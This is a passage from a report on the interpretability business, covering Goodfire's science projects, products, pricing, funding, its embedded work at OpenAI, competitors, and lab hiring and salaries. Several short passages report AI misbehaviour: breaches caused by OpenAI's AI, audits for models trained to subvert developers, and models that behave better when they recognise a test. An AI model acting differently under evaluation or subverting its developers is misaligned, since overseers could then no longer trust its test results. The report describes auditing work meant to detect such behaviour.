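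Goodfire has called this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data that people adapt to many tasks), which is premature for a correlation in about a hundred people. A statistician who knew the cancer research could have calculated the same 2,478 numbers without Pleiades or an SAE. The SAE was useful because it gave the team a reason to look at fragment length first among thousands of possibilities, which Goodfire aptly calls "hypothesis triage".

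Before doctors could use the result, the signal would have to hold up in larger and more varied groups, and Goodfire says this validation is under way. Researchers would also have to rule out confounders, such as differences in how clinics handle blood samples, and establish through laboratory work why Alzheimer's would change fragment length.

A new test would also have to improve on existing ones. WashU's *FDA clears blood test to aid evaluation for Alzheimer's disease* (2026) describes PrecivityAD2, which measures amyloid and tau proteins in blood and detects the amyloid plaques of Alzheimer's with more than 90% accuracy. Fragment length might therefore be most useful as an addition to protein tests. The rise from 89% to 97% is encouraging, but it applies to the full Pleiades model, not the 11 measurements. SANDBOX, a clinical study at 15 sites in the UK, also uses the full model.

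### DNA, genetic variants and new materials

Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, trained its Evo 2 models on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. In Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2*, researchers trained SAEs on several layers of the 7-billion-parameter version, then focused on the 26th of its 32 layers. They found features for DNA that codes for proteins, for the helices and sheets those proteins fold into, and for prophages, which are stretches of viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome. The analysis became part of the Evo 2 paper in Nature.

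Biologists already knew about all of these, so the match is not a discovery. It is still good evidence that the features represent real biology, because nobody had labelled the training data. Patrick Hsu, Arc's co-founder, went further in Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, where he credited the tools with extracting "novel biological concepts".

In *LAMBDA*, an independent group (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) later tested the prophage feature on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 known prophages. In some genomes the feature was active at the prophages, but in others it was noisy or active elsewhere. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the feature scored 0.636, an ordinary classifier trained on Evo 2 scored 0.680, and geNomad, an existing tool, scored about 0.79. The feature's score is impressive given that it came from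 unlabelled data, but geNomad is the better choice for anyone who just wants to find prophages.

Goodfire's work with Mayo Clinic, announced in September 2025, also uses Evo 2. It concerns genetic variants, the small differences in DNA between people. The public database ClinVar lists 4.2 million of them, and the health effects of roughly 2 million are uncertain. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes a probe that separates harmful variants from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 cases. Other probes estimate which known functions a variant disrupts, and a language model uses their output to write an explanation. A second language model rated these explanations 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for explanations written without the probes.

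An overall AUROC can look better than it should because some types of variant are nearly always harmful. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* mentions a test on farm animals in which the model's score fell from 0.921 to 0.844 when researchers compared only variants of the same type. Goodfire reports that its probe also beat existing tools when compared within each variant type, which partly answers the concern.

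Goodfire did the materials work with Radical AI, a company that designs materials and makes them in robotic laboratories. *Using Self-Correcting Search to Accelerate Materials Discovery* describes their work with MatterGen, a model that generates crystal structures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The aim was to find materials with a band gap of 4 to 6 electronvolts, a property that determines how a material conducts electricity. Only 6.5% of MatterGen's suggestions were in that range and also stable, new and different from one another.

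The researchers trained a probe to predict the finished material's band gap from the activations at each step. The system accepted every step that improved the prediction and accepted the others with a probability that fell as the prediction got worse. This produced about 30% more viable candidates, or roughly 85 in every 1,000 instead of 65.

All of these figures come from calculated properties, and Goodfire does not report that anyone has made any of the materials. A laboratory could also get about 30% more candidates by running MatterGen for longer and filtering the results. The probe is therefore worth paying for mainly if generating or checking candidates is expensive.

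### Whether anyone paid

Prima Mente is the most likely of the four to have paid Goodfire. Goodfire's customer story lists the services it provided, and SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) calls Prima Mente one of its first customers, but neither source gives a price. Arc Institute lists Goodfire among its scientific collaborators on Evo 2, and neither organisation has mentioned a fee.

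Goodfire might even end up paying Mayo Clinic. According to Goodfire's announcement, Mayo has a financial interest in the technology and will spend any revenue on its non-profit work. Goodfire's *Partnering with Radical AI to Advance Materials Science with Interpretability* doesn't mention payment, though Radical AI had recently raised $55 million and could presumably afford to pay. Goodfire therefore has one probable contract of unknown size and three partnerships that may have been worth more to it as demonstrations than as income.

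### Why SAEs may suit science better than chat products

Because SAEs need no labels, they can find patterns that scientists have not yet described. Goodfire acknowledges that its variant probes can detect only known biological mechanisms, and suggests using SAEs to look for others. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues for this use more generally.

Researchers can also tolerate unreliable features better than product teams can. A monitor's mistake may stop a customer's work, but testing ten hypotheses from an SAE may be worthwhile even if only one survives. Access is also easier, because Prima Mente owns Pleiades and could give Goodfire the model's activations, and anyone can download Evo 2.

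Evo 2's output can be controlled to some extent without steering. Goodfire points out that a model that "only speaks nucleotide" cannot be prompted as a language model can, which would make steering more valuable, but Arc Institute describes research showing that Evo 2 can learn from examples placed in its input. Arc has also fine-tuned Evo 2 to design viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of 285 designs worked in the laboratory. It used other predictive models to guide Evo 2 in designing DNA with particular physical properties. Goodfire called its own steering of Evo 2 early-stage, so the case for reading these models is much stronger than the case for steering them.

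SAEs are only one option, even for reading models. The work on variants and on materials used probes, and simpler statistics often predict just as well. *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* (Kalra, Paulin and Sedlazeck, 2026) compared ways to remove false reports of large insertions and deletions in a genome. A random forest using 15 ordinary measurements had an F1 score of 95.7%. The best classifier using SAE features from Evo 2 scored 92.4%, below the 93.8% for the reports without extra filtering.

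That comparison slightly favors the random forest, which also used the number of sequencing reads supporting each reported variant, while the SAE used only the DNA around it. Without any labels, the SAE still learned a feature that was active on deletions of Alu elements, short sequences that recur throughout the human genome. Of the deletions that activated this feature, 98.7% overlapped known Alu elements. Kalra and colleagues recommend SAEs for generating hypotheses and the simpler model for filtering.

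Simple methods can be easy to interpret too. *Inflammation-linked aging signals in frozen single-cell foundation models* compares large models of cells with principal component analysis, a standard technique that summarises gene activity as a small set of weighted sums. Using 50 of these sums predicted people's ages at least as well as the best large model in all five cohorts, and the weights show directly which genes matter. The large models also let researchers change a feature and see whether the predicted age changes. An owner should ask for the simple analysis first and pay for an SAE if the large model predicts something the simple one misses.

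The need for domain knowledge limits how far SAE skills transfer. Training the SAE on Pleiades followed a standard recipe, but someone also had to recognise what a length of 167 letters meant, choose sensible statistics and consider differences between batches of blood samples. SAEs are also getting easier to learn. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a free software library for DNA models, includes a module that trains an SAE and matches its features to biological measurements, though its makers call the module an initial step and not a validated tool for discovery. For this kind of work, a biologist who learns to use SAEs may be a better hire than an SAE specialist who has yet to learn the biology.

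## How interpretability companies sell this work, and to whom

Goodfire is a San Francisco public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Its customers and partners include Rakuten and Mayo Clinic. Since 2024 it has offered its work in five forms.

| Offer | Buyers | Price | Who does the specialist work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ember, a developer interface (December 2024 to February 2026) | Developers and researchers | $0.35 to $1.90 per million tokens | The customer |
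| Custom projects | Organisations with a valuable model or a hard problem | Can reach seven figures | Goodfire's engineers |
| Silico, a research platform (from April 2026) | Teams that train models | $1,000 per seat per month | A software agent, directed by the customer |
| Monitors on Baseten (from October 2026) | Companies that run models there | About $185 per million exchanges | Goodfire, before the sale |
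| Researchers inside OpenAI (from November 2026) | OpenAI | Unknown | Goodfire's researchers |

### Selling to developers

Goodfire first tried to sell to ordinary software developers. In the August 2024 press release on its first funding round, *Goodfire Raises $7M to Break Open the Black Box of Generative AI* (01net), the company promised tools for editing a model's behaviour from the inside, which it compared to brain surgery. It said these would reduce expensive retraining and trial and error with prompts, so it was competing with prompting from the start.

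Ember followed that December. Contrary Research lists some of the uses that Goodfire suggested for it:

- sorting tweets by how sarcastic they are
- classifying financial news as good or bad for investors
- switching to longer instructions when a user asks for code
- fetching extra documents when a conversation turns to a particular brand
- making a model forget what it knows about celebrities

A developer could do most of these with a prompt or a small text classifier. The exception is making a model forget something, because a model told not to discuss a celebrity still has the information.

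Ember's users were mostly researchers. More than 200 researchers in 15 countries used Goodfire's tools at a hackathon in November 2024. By August 2025, according to Contrary, hundreds of researchers were using Ember for basic interpretability research, and the number of tokens it processed was nearly tripling every month. Contrary does not give the starting number, and tripling is easy from a small base. Researchers also tend to have small budgets. At Ember's usage limit, one organisation could spend about $50,000 a year on the larger model, so Goodfire would have needed 20 organisations using it at that limit all year to earn $1 million.

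In December 2025, Goodfire's customer stories page, *Backed by $59M from Menlo, Lightspeed, Anthropic and other leading investors*, still claimed that businesses were using Ember in production. Goodfire withdrew Ember two months later, partly because steering worked poorly, but the pricing would have been a problem even if steering had worked better. Charging by the token suits a service that customers use constantly, and most of Ember's users seem to have wanted to study models, which takes far fewer tokens than running a busy product.

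### Selling custom projects

For custom work, Goodfire's forward-deployed engineers join the customer's own project. The podcast The Cognitive Revolution reports that these engagements "can easily reach 7 figures". That figure comes from the host's introduction to the cheaper Silico, not from a published price. In its February 2026 funding announcement, Goodfire said it chose partners selectively from teams building frontier systems or systems where mistakes are serious. It also invited a few "design partners" who wanted custom models.

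These customers want an answer or a working system, as Prima Mente and Rakuten did, and don't need to care whether it uses an SAE. A large fee for such a project covers judgement about which method to use, ordinary engineering and knowledge of the customer's field, as well as skill with activations.

Custom work suits an organisation that controls a valuable model, has a question that prompting can't answer and employs nobody who could investigate it. There may not be many such organisations. The work is also hard to expand, because every new project needs more engineers.

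### What a Silico seat has to replace

A Silico seat costs $12,000 a year, so a $1 million project costs about the same as 83 seats. The difference is mostly labour. If a specialist works 2,000 hours a year and costs Goodfire $500,000, including overheads, each hour costs $250. A $1 million fee would then cover 4,000 hours, enough for two people for a year, with nothing left for computing or profit. A seat would cover 48 hours, so a customer who used half a day of a specialist's time each month would leave nothing for developing the software.

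Silico can therefore make money only if its agent does nearly all the work that the forward-deployed engineers used to do. Goodfire could then increase its revenue without hiring staff at the same rate. On the same assumptions, earning $12 million a year would take either 12 custom projects and 24 engineers, or 1,000 Silico seats and a number of engineers that would depend mainly on the software.

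How much a customer saves with Silico depends on whether it needs a specialist to direct the agent. A team of ten would pay $120,000 a year for ten seats, about an eighth of the cost of a $1 million project. Hiring an interpretability specialist at $500,000 to ask the right questions and check the answers would raise the total to $620,000. If the team's existing engineers could do this themselves, Silico would be far cheaper than the project, but its success would create few jobs for specialists outside Goodfire.

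Goodfire still seems to give customers some help with its software. On the product's web page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, the company asks visitors to request access. Verdantix, a research firm, describes a macOS version that individual researchers can download, a business version that runs on the customer's own machines, and some consulting alongside both. Verdantix also mentions users in life sciences, robotics and language models. Goodfire plans special prices and grants for safety researchers, many of whom presumably could not afford $12,000 a year.

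Goodfire's *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance* (2026) reports that the company passed a type of independent security audit that large businesses often require before giving a supplier access to their data. Passing the audit removes an obstacle to selling Silico to these businesses, but does not show that they are buying it.

### Selling monitors through a host

Baseten gives Goodfire access to companies that would never commission a research project. Newcomer's *Booming AI Revenues Boost Inference Startups to Decacorn Status* reported in May 2026 that Baseten was seeking up to $1 billion at an $11 billion valuation. Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo Ventures, said that many model-hosting companies were growing several times over from a base of more than $100 million.

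A host can already access the activations of the models it runs, so its customers do not have to modify an inference engine themselves. According to Newcomer, hosts sell rather similar services, and customers may switch between them to get the best price. A host might keep some of these customers by offering a monitor that works only on its service.

The buyer gets a finished detector and does not need to know what an activation is. This is probably the easiest way to sell interpretability work to an ordinary business, but each sale is small. If customers paid $185 per million exchanges and Goodfire kept all of it, the company would need about 5.4 billion exchanges a year, or 15 million a day, to match the revenue from one $1 million project. Baseten presumably takes a share, so Goodfire would need even more. Goodfire can earn much from the monitors only if it builds each one once and many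 companies use it.

### Funding, valuation and the talks with OpenAI

Goodfire has raised $207 million in three rounds. It announced the first in 2024, and Silicon Valley Daily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) describes the second.

| Date | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Not published |
| April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | $200 million |
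| February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | $1.25 billion |

Goodfire's valuation rose more than sixfold in ten months, but none of the three announcements mentions revenue. Even if Goodfire had no customers, $1.25 billion would be a reasonable price if it had a one in ten chance of eventually being worth $12.5 billion and would otherwise be worth nothing.

If investors in a mature Goodfire would pay 20 times its annual revenue, a generous multiple for a software company, a valuation of $1.25 billion would require annual revenue of $62.5 million. That equals about 5,200 Silico seats or 62 projects of $1 million. A valuation of $5 billion would require $250 million, or about 20,800 seats. Since Silico is useful mainly to teams that train models or do substantial further training, investors must expect either many more such teams or new products.

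Anthropic's investment in Goodfire is also weak evidence of sales. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this kind of interpretability "among the best bets" for turning opaque models into ones that people can understand and steer, but that was an opinion about research. The investment was also small, at $1 million or 2% of the round, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news report from November 2026. Anthropic has its own large interpretability team and may never need to buy anything from Goodfire.

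The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026. At the time, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. According to IT之家's account of that report, a senior OpenAI executive suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making some other commercial arrangement. The two companies did not agree on a sale. Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several AI developers.

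The $5 billion figure, four times the February valuation, shows how much a frontier lab might pay for interpretability in an emergency, but it is weak evidence of Goodfire's sales. OpenAI would have acquired a team of specialists and their platform, and could have stopped rivals from using either. It might have paid a great deal for that even if Goodfire had hardly any revenue. The suggestion also didn't lead to a deal, and discussing a price doesn't commit a company to paying it.

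By staying independent, Goodfire is betting that several labs will become customers. The main risk, according to Contrary, is that the leading labs have the money to develop their own tools and hire away Goodfire's staff. OpenAI's interest is some evidence against this, because the company already had interpretability researchers and still looked outside for help. But the breaches were unusual, and a lab that needs outside help after a crisis may not want it every year.

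### Goodfire's researchers at OpenAI

The companies did reach a smaller agreement. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The others were Apollo Research; METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents; and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab.

Goodfire's researchers will use the company's own platform to study the internals of OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's terms, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in his newsletter thezvi, the main purpose is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", and the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who are to use the findings to make their models safer. Goodfire will also publish findings as the work goes on. IT之家 reports that Goodfire calls the work model forensics, which means examining a model's internal computation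 for known risks and for odd behaviour that ordinary monitoring may miss.

The other assessors have more specific assignments. Apollo, for example, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months and then publish two reports. It will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind such subversion. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four assessors', since the company says only that it will have "deep access".

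OpenAI has some control over what all four can publish. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors may publish after OpenAI has removed confidential information. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI cannot request a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stricter limit, barring Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire may face a similar limit, which would matter a lot because models still in training are unreleased.

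It is unclear whether OpenAI pays Goodfire. Transluce says it accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks "a lot like" contract work, and the terms fit that view, since Goodfire debugs OpenAI's training runs and reports to its researchers as a supplier would. If OpenAI is paying, this is the best evidence so far that a frontier lab will buy interpretability work from an outside firm. Otherwise, Goodfire is working for free, in the hope of a later sale or for the sake of its safety mission. OpenAI's interest seems genuine either way. In October, several of its employees had responded very enthusiastically to neuron research by Goodfire's Nick Cammarata, as Mowshowitz recorded in *I Can See Everything*.

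#### The dispute over access

Most criticism of the programme concerns Altman's promise in September 2026 that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow. She said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual researchers and chooses which staff they may interview.

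OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can ask the company to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said assessors would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

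The critics are right that this falls short of the promise. Transluce, which has no obvious reason to understate its own access, says its terms are not comparable to an employee's. However, the restrictions matter more for public oversight than for the market. A supplier that debugs a training run needs the model's activations and someone to explain the data, but not the company's Slack. Korbak similarly said that auditing works only if the auditors have the access of an employee, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", and Goodfire's assignment is close to such a job.

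Goodfire's business ties also make its independence as an auditor doubtful. OpenAI considered buying the company, Anthropic owns a small part of it, and it hopes to win their competitors as customers. OpenAI's protocols include rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which should help. Readers should still treat what Goodfire publishes about OpenAI's models as a supplier's account of its own work.

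Part of this demand comes from political commitments. According to ITPro, OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. If other developers have to meet similar commitments, they may also bring in outside specialists. But a developer could meet a general duty to be assessed without any interpretability work. METR and Transluce, for example, are examining OpenAI's models mainly through their behaviour, records and test results.

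### Other sellers

Contrary's profile of Goodfire, from about August 2025, describes several competitors, most of them very small. In the table, Docent is Transluce's tool for analysing what AI agents do.

| Seller | What it offers | Works on activations? | Size or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilde | Sieve, a system for applying SAEs; later, infrastructure that makes interpretability models cheaper to train | Yes | Raised $8 million |
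| Reticular | SAEs and feature steering for protein models | Yes | Founded in 2024 |
| Wisent | Guardrails that read and change activations | Yes | Raised £250,000 to £500,000 |
| Weights & Biases | Dashboards for tracking training and monitoring models | No | Bought by CoreWeave in March 2025 |
| Transluce | Docent | No | Nonprofit |

Tilde came closest to competing with Ember, and released Sieve a week before Ember's launch. Like Goodfire, it later moved away from selling control over a model's behaviour. Two firms are too few to establish a pattern, but both had a working product and good reason to continue with it. Wisent chose simple filters that a customer can build from a small dataset in minutes. These would cost less than training an SAE, but Wisent would still have to show that they work better than a prompt. Reticular works on protein models, where prompting is not a competing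 method, and has shown that steering can change how much of a protein is exposed to the surrounding liquid.

Weights & Biases and Docent compete for the same budgets as interpretability companies, but without using activations. A company whose agent keeps failing can search the agent's records for the point where it goes wrong, and this works just as well with a closed model that the company rents. Tools that read only outputs therefore have many more potential customers than tools that need activations.

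Contrary also cites an estimate of about $10 billion for the "explainable AI" market in 2025, rising to about $25 billion by 2030. These figures are of little use for judging demand for steering or SAEs because explainable AI is a much older and broader category. Much of its software explains the predictions of conventional statistical models, such as those banks use to approve loans. Some of the tools, including InterpretML, are free.

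The commercial evidence for SAEs and steering therefore depends heavily on Goodfire. It is the only one of these firms with published prices for both a steering interface and an interpretability platform, and the only one with a well-documented SAE product at a large company. Most of the detail comes from Goodfire, or from investors and interviewers who rely on what it tells them. Goodfire also has unusual advantages. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, founded DeepMind's interpretability team, and it has raised about 26 times as much as Tilde, so a small consultancy with the same technical skills could not assume that the same customers would hire it. Contrary gives no sales figures for any of the smaller firms, so there is no good example yet of an interpretability company that supports itself on customer revenue.

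## What frontier labs hire for

Most people who want to earn a living from these skills will need a salaried job, and the best-known employers are the frontier labs, which train the most capable general models. Their job advertisements list the duties and often the pay, but the people the labs hire may not match the ideal applicants described.

### What the advertisements ask for

In 2026 Anthropic advertised several kinds of interpretability job. Its *Research Engineer, Interpretability* builds the software researchers use to read and alter activations, its *Research Scientist, Interpretability* designs the experiments, and its *Software Engineer, Infrastructure, Interpretability* runs the storage, security and computing behind them. OpenAI's *Researcher, Interpretability* (2026) combines research with some of that engineering. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment,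 DeepMind* (2026) has interpretability as one of several duties.

| Post | Date | Annual pay | Main qualifications | SAEs or steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, research engineer | 2026 | $315,000 to $560,000 | At least 5 to 10 years of building software | Both are part of the work, neither is a requirement |
| Anthropic, research scientist | Spring 2026 | $350,000 to $850,000 | A strong research record in any field, some interpretability work | SAE papers are background reading |
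| Anthropic, infrastructure engineer | August 2026 | $320,000 to $485,000 | Experience of running secure, large-scale systems | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, interpretability researcher | By March 2026 | Not stated | A PhD or research experience, 2 years of research engineering | Not mentioned |
| Google DeepMind, safety research engineer | August 2026 | $174,000 to $253,000, plus bonus and equity | 3 years of software or machine learning | Not mentioned |

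None of the three employers requires experience with SAEs or steering. Anthropic comes closest by requiring research scientists to have done some interpretability work, but an applicant could meet that requirement without having trained an SAE. OpenAI prefers experience in AI safety, mechanistic interpretability or "spiritually related disciplines".

The research engineer post matches these skills best. Anthropic lists applying steering vectors and training "dictionary learning models", the family that includes SAEs, as part of the job, and says applicants need no research experience. An earlier version of the advertisement offered the same pay but asked for some experience of empirical AI research and did not mention steering. Anthropic may simply have split one job into two, but the change also fits with steering having become routine enough for a good engineer to learn after being hired.

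### The engineering behind the research

Anthropic compares training SAEs to pretraining, the long first stage of building a language model, because both involve keeping a huge job stable across thousands of chips. Preparing the data is also difficult. When Anthropic tried to interest engineers in this work in 2024, the first problem it described was how to shuffle activations.

An engineer can shuffle activations for training without knowing what a feature is. Shuffling matters because neighbouring tokens in a text have similar activations, and training usually goes better on a random mix of examples. It is trivial if the data fit in one computer's memory, but Anthropic collects petabytes. A standard solution is to send each activation to one of 10,000 files chosen at random, then shuffle each file separately and read the files one after another. Each petabyte (a million gigabytes) adds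 about 100 gigabytes to each file, which a large server can hold in memory. The result is as random as shuffling everything at once.

Steering a large model for many researchers is similar work. One sample project in the research engineer job posting is a system for altering a model's internals at scale, which Anthropic likens to Golden Gate Claude "but for safety research". Like Goodfire with Kimi K2, Anthropic has had to customise the software that runs its models.

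For the infrastructure post, Anthropic wants an engineer to build a hardened environment where researchers can experiment directly on the weights of its best models without making them easier to steal. Unlike open weights, these are among the lab's most valuable secrets. The engineer would also set rules for access to private data, decide how long to keep petabytes of results, and build tools for allocating chips. Experience with cloud systems, access management or security testing helps, and again Anthropic requires no research experience. It describes the role as an early hire in a new effort, so more hires may follow.

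### Which skill is scarce

Anthropic says that engineering and infrastructure have become a bottleneck as its interpretability research has matured, which it had predicted in 2024. This and the qualifications it asks for suggest that it has more trouble finding experienced systems engineers than people who can train an SAE. That is plausible because a student can learn the basics of SAEs at home on a small open-weight model, but hardly anyone outside a large company has had to keep thousands of chips in use.

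However, the advertisements may understate the value of knowing SAEs, because employers recruit for skills their own staff lack. Anthropic published much of the best-known research on SAEs and has people who can teach new colleagues. A company without such a team would have to hire people with the knowledge or buy it from a company like Goodfire. Google DeepMind also has an experienced team, but it still looked for some hands-on interpretability research experience when it set up a group to make its production models safer with methods based on their internals.

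Research ability is scarce too. Anthropic pays its highest interpretability salaries for the scientist role, which requires a record of strong research and the ability to cope with messy experiments. The research can be in any field, so a physicist with a strong research record and one interpretability project might be a better candidate than someone who has spent years learning SAE techniques but has discovered little.

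On the application form for the scientist's post, Anthropic asks for publications and sends people who have none to the engineer's post, for which it wants at least five years of experience building software. A recent graduate with a good SAE project but no publications or career in software does not clearly fit either post. Anthropic encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every requirement. According to its *Shape how AI meets the world*, about half of its technical staff had no machine learning experience when they joined, though many of them presumably had years of experience in something else.

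Engineers who already work on large systems are in a much better position. Anthropic advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers, because they will do better in the interviews, and says that engineers are often first authors on its papers. Such an engineer could probably learn enough about activations in a few months to be useful. A researcher would find it harder to get practice running training jobs across thousands of chips.

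### What the teams do before a release

Anthropic uses interpretability in safety audits of its frontier models and warns applicants that these audits have "real deadlines" and require high reliability. The infrastructure engineer would help turn research code into "dependable audit pipelines". This work differs from writing papers because an audit needs to be finished before the model launches to serve its purpose.

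A common problem in such audits is that a model may recognise the test and behave better than it would in real use. Google DeepMind calls this eval awareness and lists addressing it among the practical uses of interpretability. Telling the model that the situation is real does not help much, because the claim may itself look like part of a test.

Steering can help auditors tell whether a model behaves well because it recognises a test. They look for features that are active in obvious tests and inactive in ordinary conversations, then turn those features down and repeat the tests. If a model that had refused to cover up a fraud now agrees to, its earlier refusal probably depended on recognising the test. As in other steering experiments, the auditors need a control, such as turning down unrelated features by the same amount.

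Anthropic used steering to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released in September 2025. According to the system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic suppressed representations linked to recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved more often in some cases. As in red-teaming, the weaknesses that make steering hard to sell matter less here, because no customer uses the steered model.

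### Product work or safety research

These audits exist only because Anthropic has models to release. But customers pay for Claude, not for the audit, and most would probably buy it without one. Similarly, drivers don't order crash tests, yet a carmaker needs test engineers for every new model. Governments require crash tests, though, whereas Anthropic largely decides for itself what an audit should include. It could replace the interpretability part with more behavioural tests if those turned out to be cheaper or more informative.

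Auditing therefore falls between research and product work. It recurs with every major release, so demand is steadier than for a research project that ends with a paper. Anthropic also expects the results to reach "real safety decisions", and if an audit can delay or change a release, the auditors are part of making the product. Still, the number of businesses using Claude could grow without creating a need for more auditors.

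Other jobs are closer to pure research or to product work. Anthropic's scientists mostly try to work out which algorithms a model has learned, and OpenAI lets its researchers aim for "demonstrable usefulness and/or long-term scalability", so they can spend time on ideas with no immediate use. Product revenue and investors pay for this safety research. Google DeepMind expects its engineers to put systems for controlling AI agents into production and to work with product teams, as its researchers did when they developed probes for Gemini.

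### Whether interpretability pays a premium

A $500,000 salary may reflect how frontier labs pay more than the demand for interpretability, so it is fairer to compare it with salaries for other technical posts at the same companies. At Anthropic, these include *Research Engineer, RL Engineering* (2025), which concerns the systems for reinforcement learning, *Research Engineer, Pretraining*, and *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training*, which covers the later stages of training. OpenAI's nearest equivalent with a published salary is *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026). At Google DeepMind, the posts to compare with the safety post are *Research Scientist, Information Quality* and *Research Engineer, Gemini Large Scale Pretraining, DeepMind* (2026).

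| Employer | Post | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reinforcement learning engineer | $500,000 to $850,000 |
| Anthropic | Pretraining engineer | $350,000 to $850,000 |
| Anthropic | Interpretability scientist | $350,000 to $850,000 |
| Anthropic | Interpretability engineer | $315,000 to $560,000 |
| Anthropic | Post-training engineer | $350,000 to $500,000 |
| Anthropic | Interpretability infrastructure engineer | $320,000 to $485,000 |
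| OpenAI | Alignment oversight researcher | $250,000 to $445,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Safety research engineer | $174,000 to $253,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Information quality scientist | $174,000 to $252,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini pretraining engineer | $147,000 to $210,000 |

Anthropic does not seem to pay extra for interpretability. Its interpretability scientists have the same salary range as its pretraining engineers. Its interpretability engineers can earn at most $560,000, while its reinforcement learning engineers start at $500,000. Anthropic asks for five or more years' experience for the interpretability job and four for the reinforcement learning job. An engineer who could do either would probably earn less in interpretability. Anthropic may be able to pay less because many people want to work on safety, or it may value faster training more highly.

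Anthropic once advertised the scientists' post at $315,000 to $560,000, the same range as for engineers. By March 2026 it was offering scientists up to $850,000, 52% more than the earlier maximum. The range is now identical to the one for pretraining, so the rise may reflect a company-wide pay scale for senior researchers rather than a rush for people who understand SAEs.

Interpretability may pay more than other safety work. An older advertisement for alignment science offered $315,000 to $340,000 at about the time when both interpretability posts paid up to $560,000. The minimum was the same, though, so the alignment post may just have covered fewer levels of seniority.

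Google's safety post pays almost the same as its information quality post. The safety post's maximum is about 20% above the Gemini pretraining post's, but Google asks for three years' experience for the safety post and accepts two years or an internship for the pretraining post. Google's figures look low beside Anthropic's partly because they exclude equity and a bonus. With the 15% target bonus, the safety post would pay about $200,000 to $291,000 before equity. Equity could completely change the comparison between the companies.

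OpenAI's interpretability job advertisement doesn't give a salary. The company now lists the job under its alignment team, so it probably pays close to the $250,000 to $445,000, plus equity, that OpenAI offers for alignment oversight. These ranges show what a lab is prepared to pay, and someone hired near the bottom of Anthropic's widest range would earn half a million dollars less than someone at the top.

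### How many posts there are

Only one of the 886 openings on OpenAI's careers page has "interpretability" in its title (Researcher, Alignment Interpretability), while 28 are for forward-deployed engineers. The alignment team is also looking for someone to study whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning, an alternative to reading its activations.

A spring 2026 version of Anthropic's *Join our team* had three entries for interpretability, compared with five for pretraining and six for reinforcement learning. One of the three was for a research manager, at $340,000 to $425,000. Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability* says the company had no such post open but was growing its team of engineers and scientists. Even for managers, it treats familiarity with interpretability as a bonus and puts experience of leading technical teams first.

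Counting job titles gives a rough picture at best. Google's safety engineers may spend all their time on interpretability without having the word in their title, and a researcher on a monitoring team may build probes. One advertisement can stay open for a year and lead to 20 hires, or close without a hire. Anthropic describes its team as fast-growing in the advertisement for the manager role but does not give the team's size.

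Even a fairly small team would be a large source of demand compared with the market for interpretability software. If a lab employed 50 interpretability engineers at $437,500, the middle of Anthropic's range, their salaries would total about $22 million a year, equal to the revenue from about 1,800 seats of Goodfire's Silico. Three such teams would equal about 5,500 seats. But they would employ only 150 people, some of them systems engineers who learned about features after they were hired.

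### Posts outside the labs

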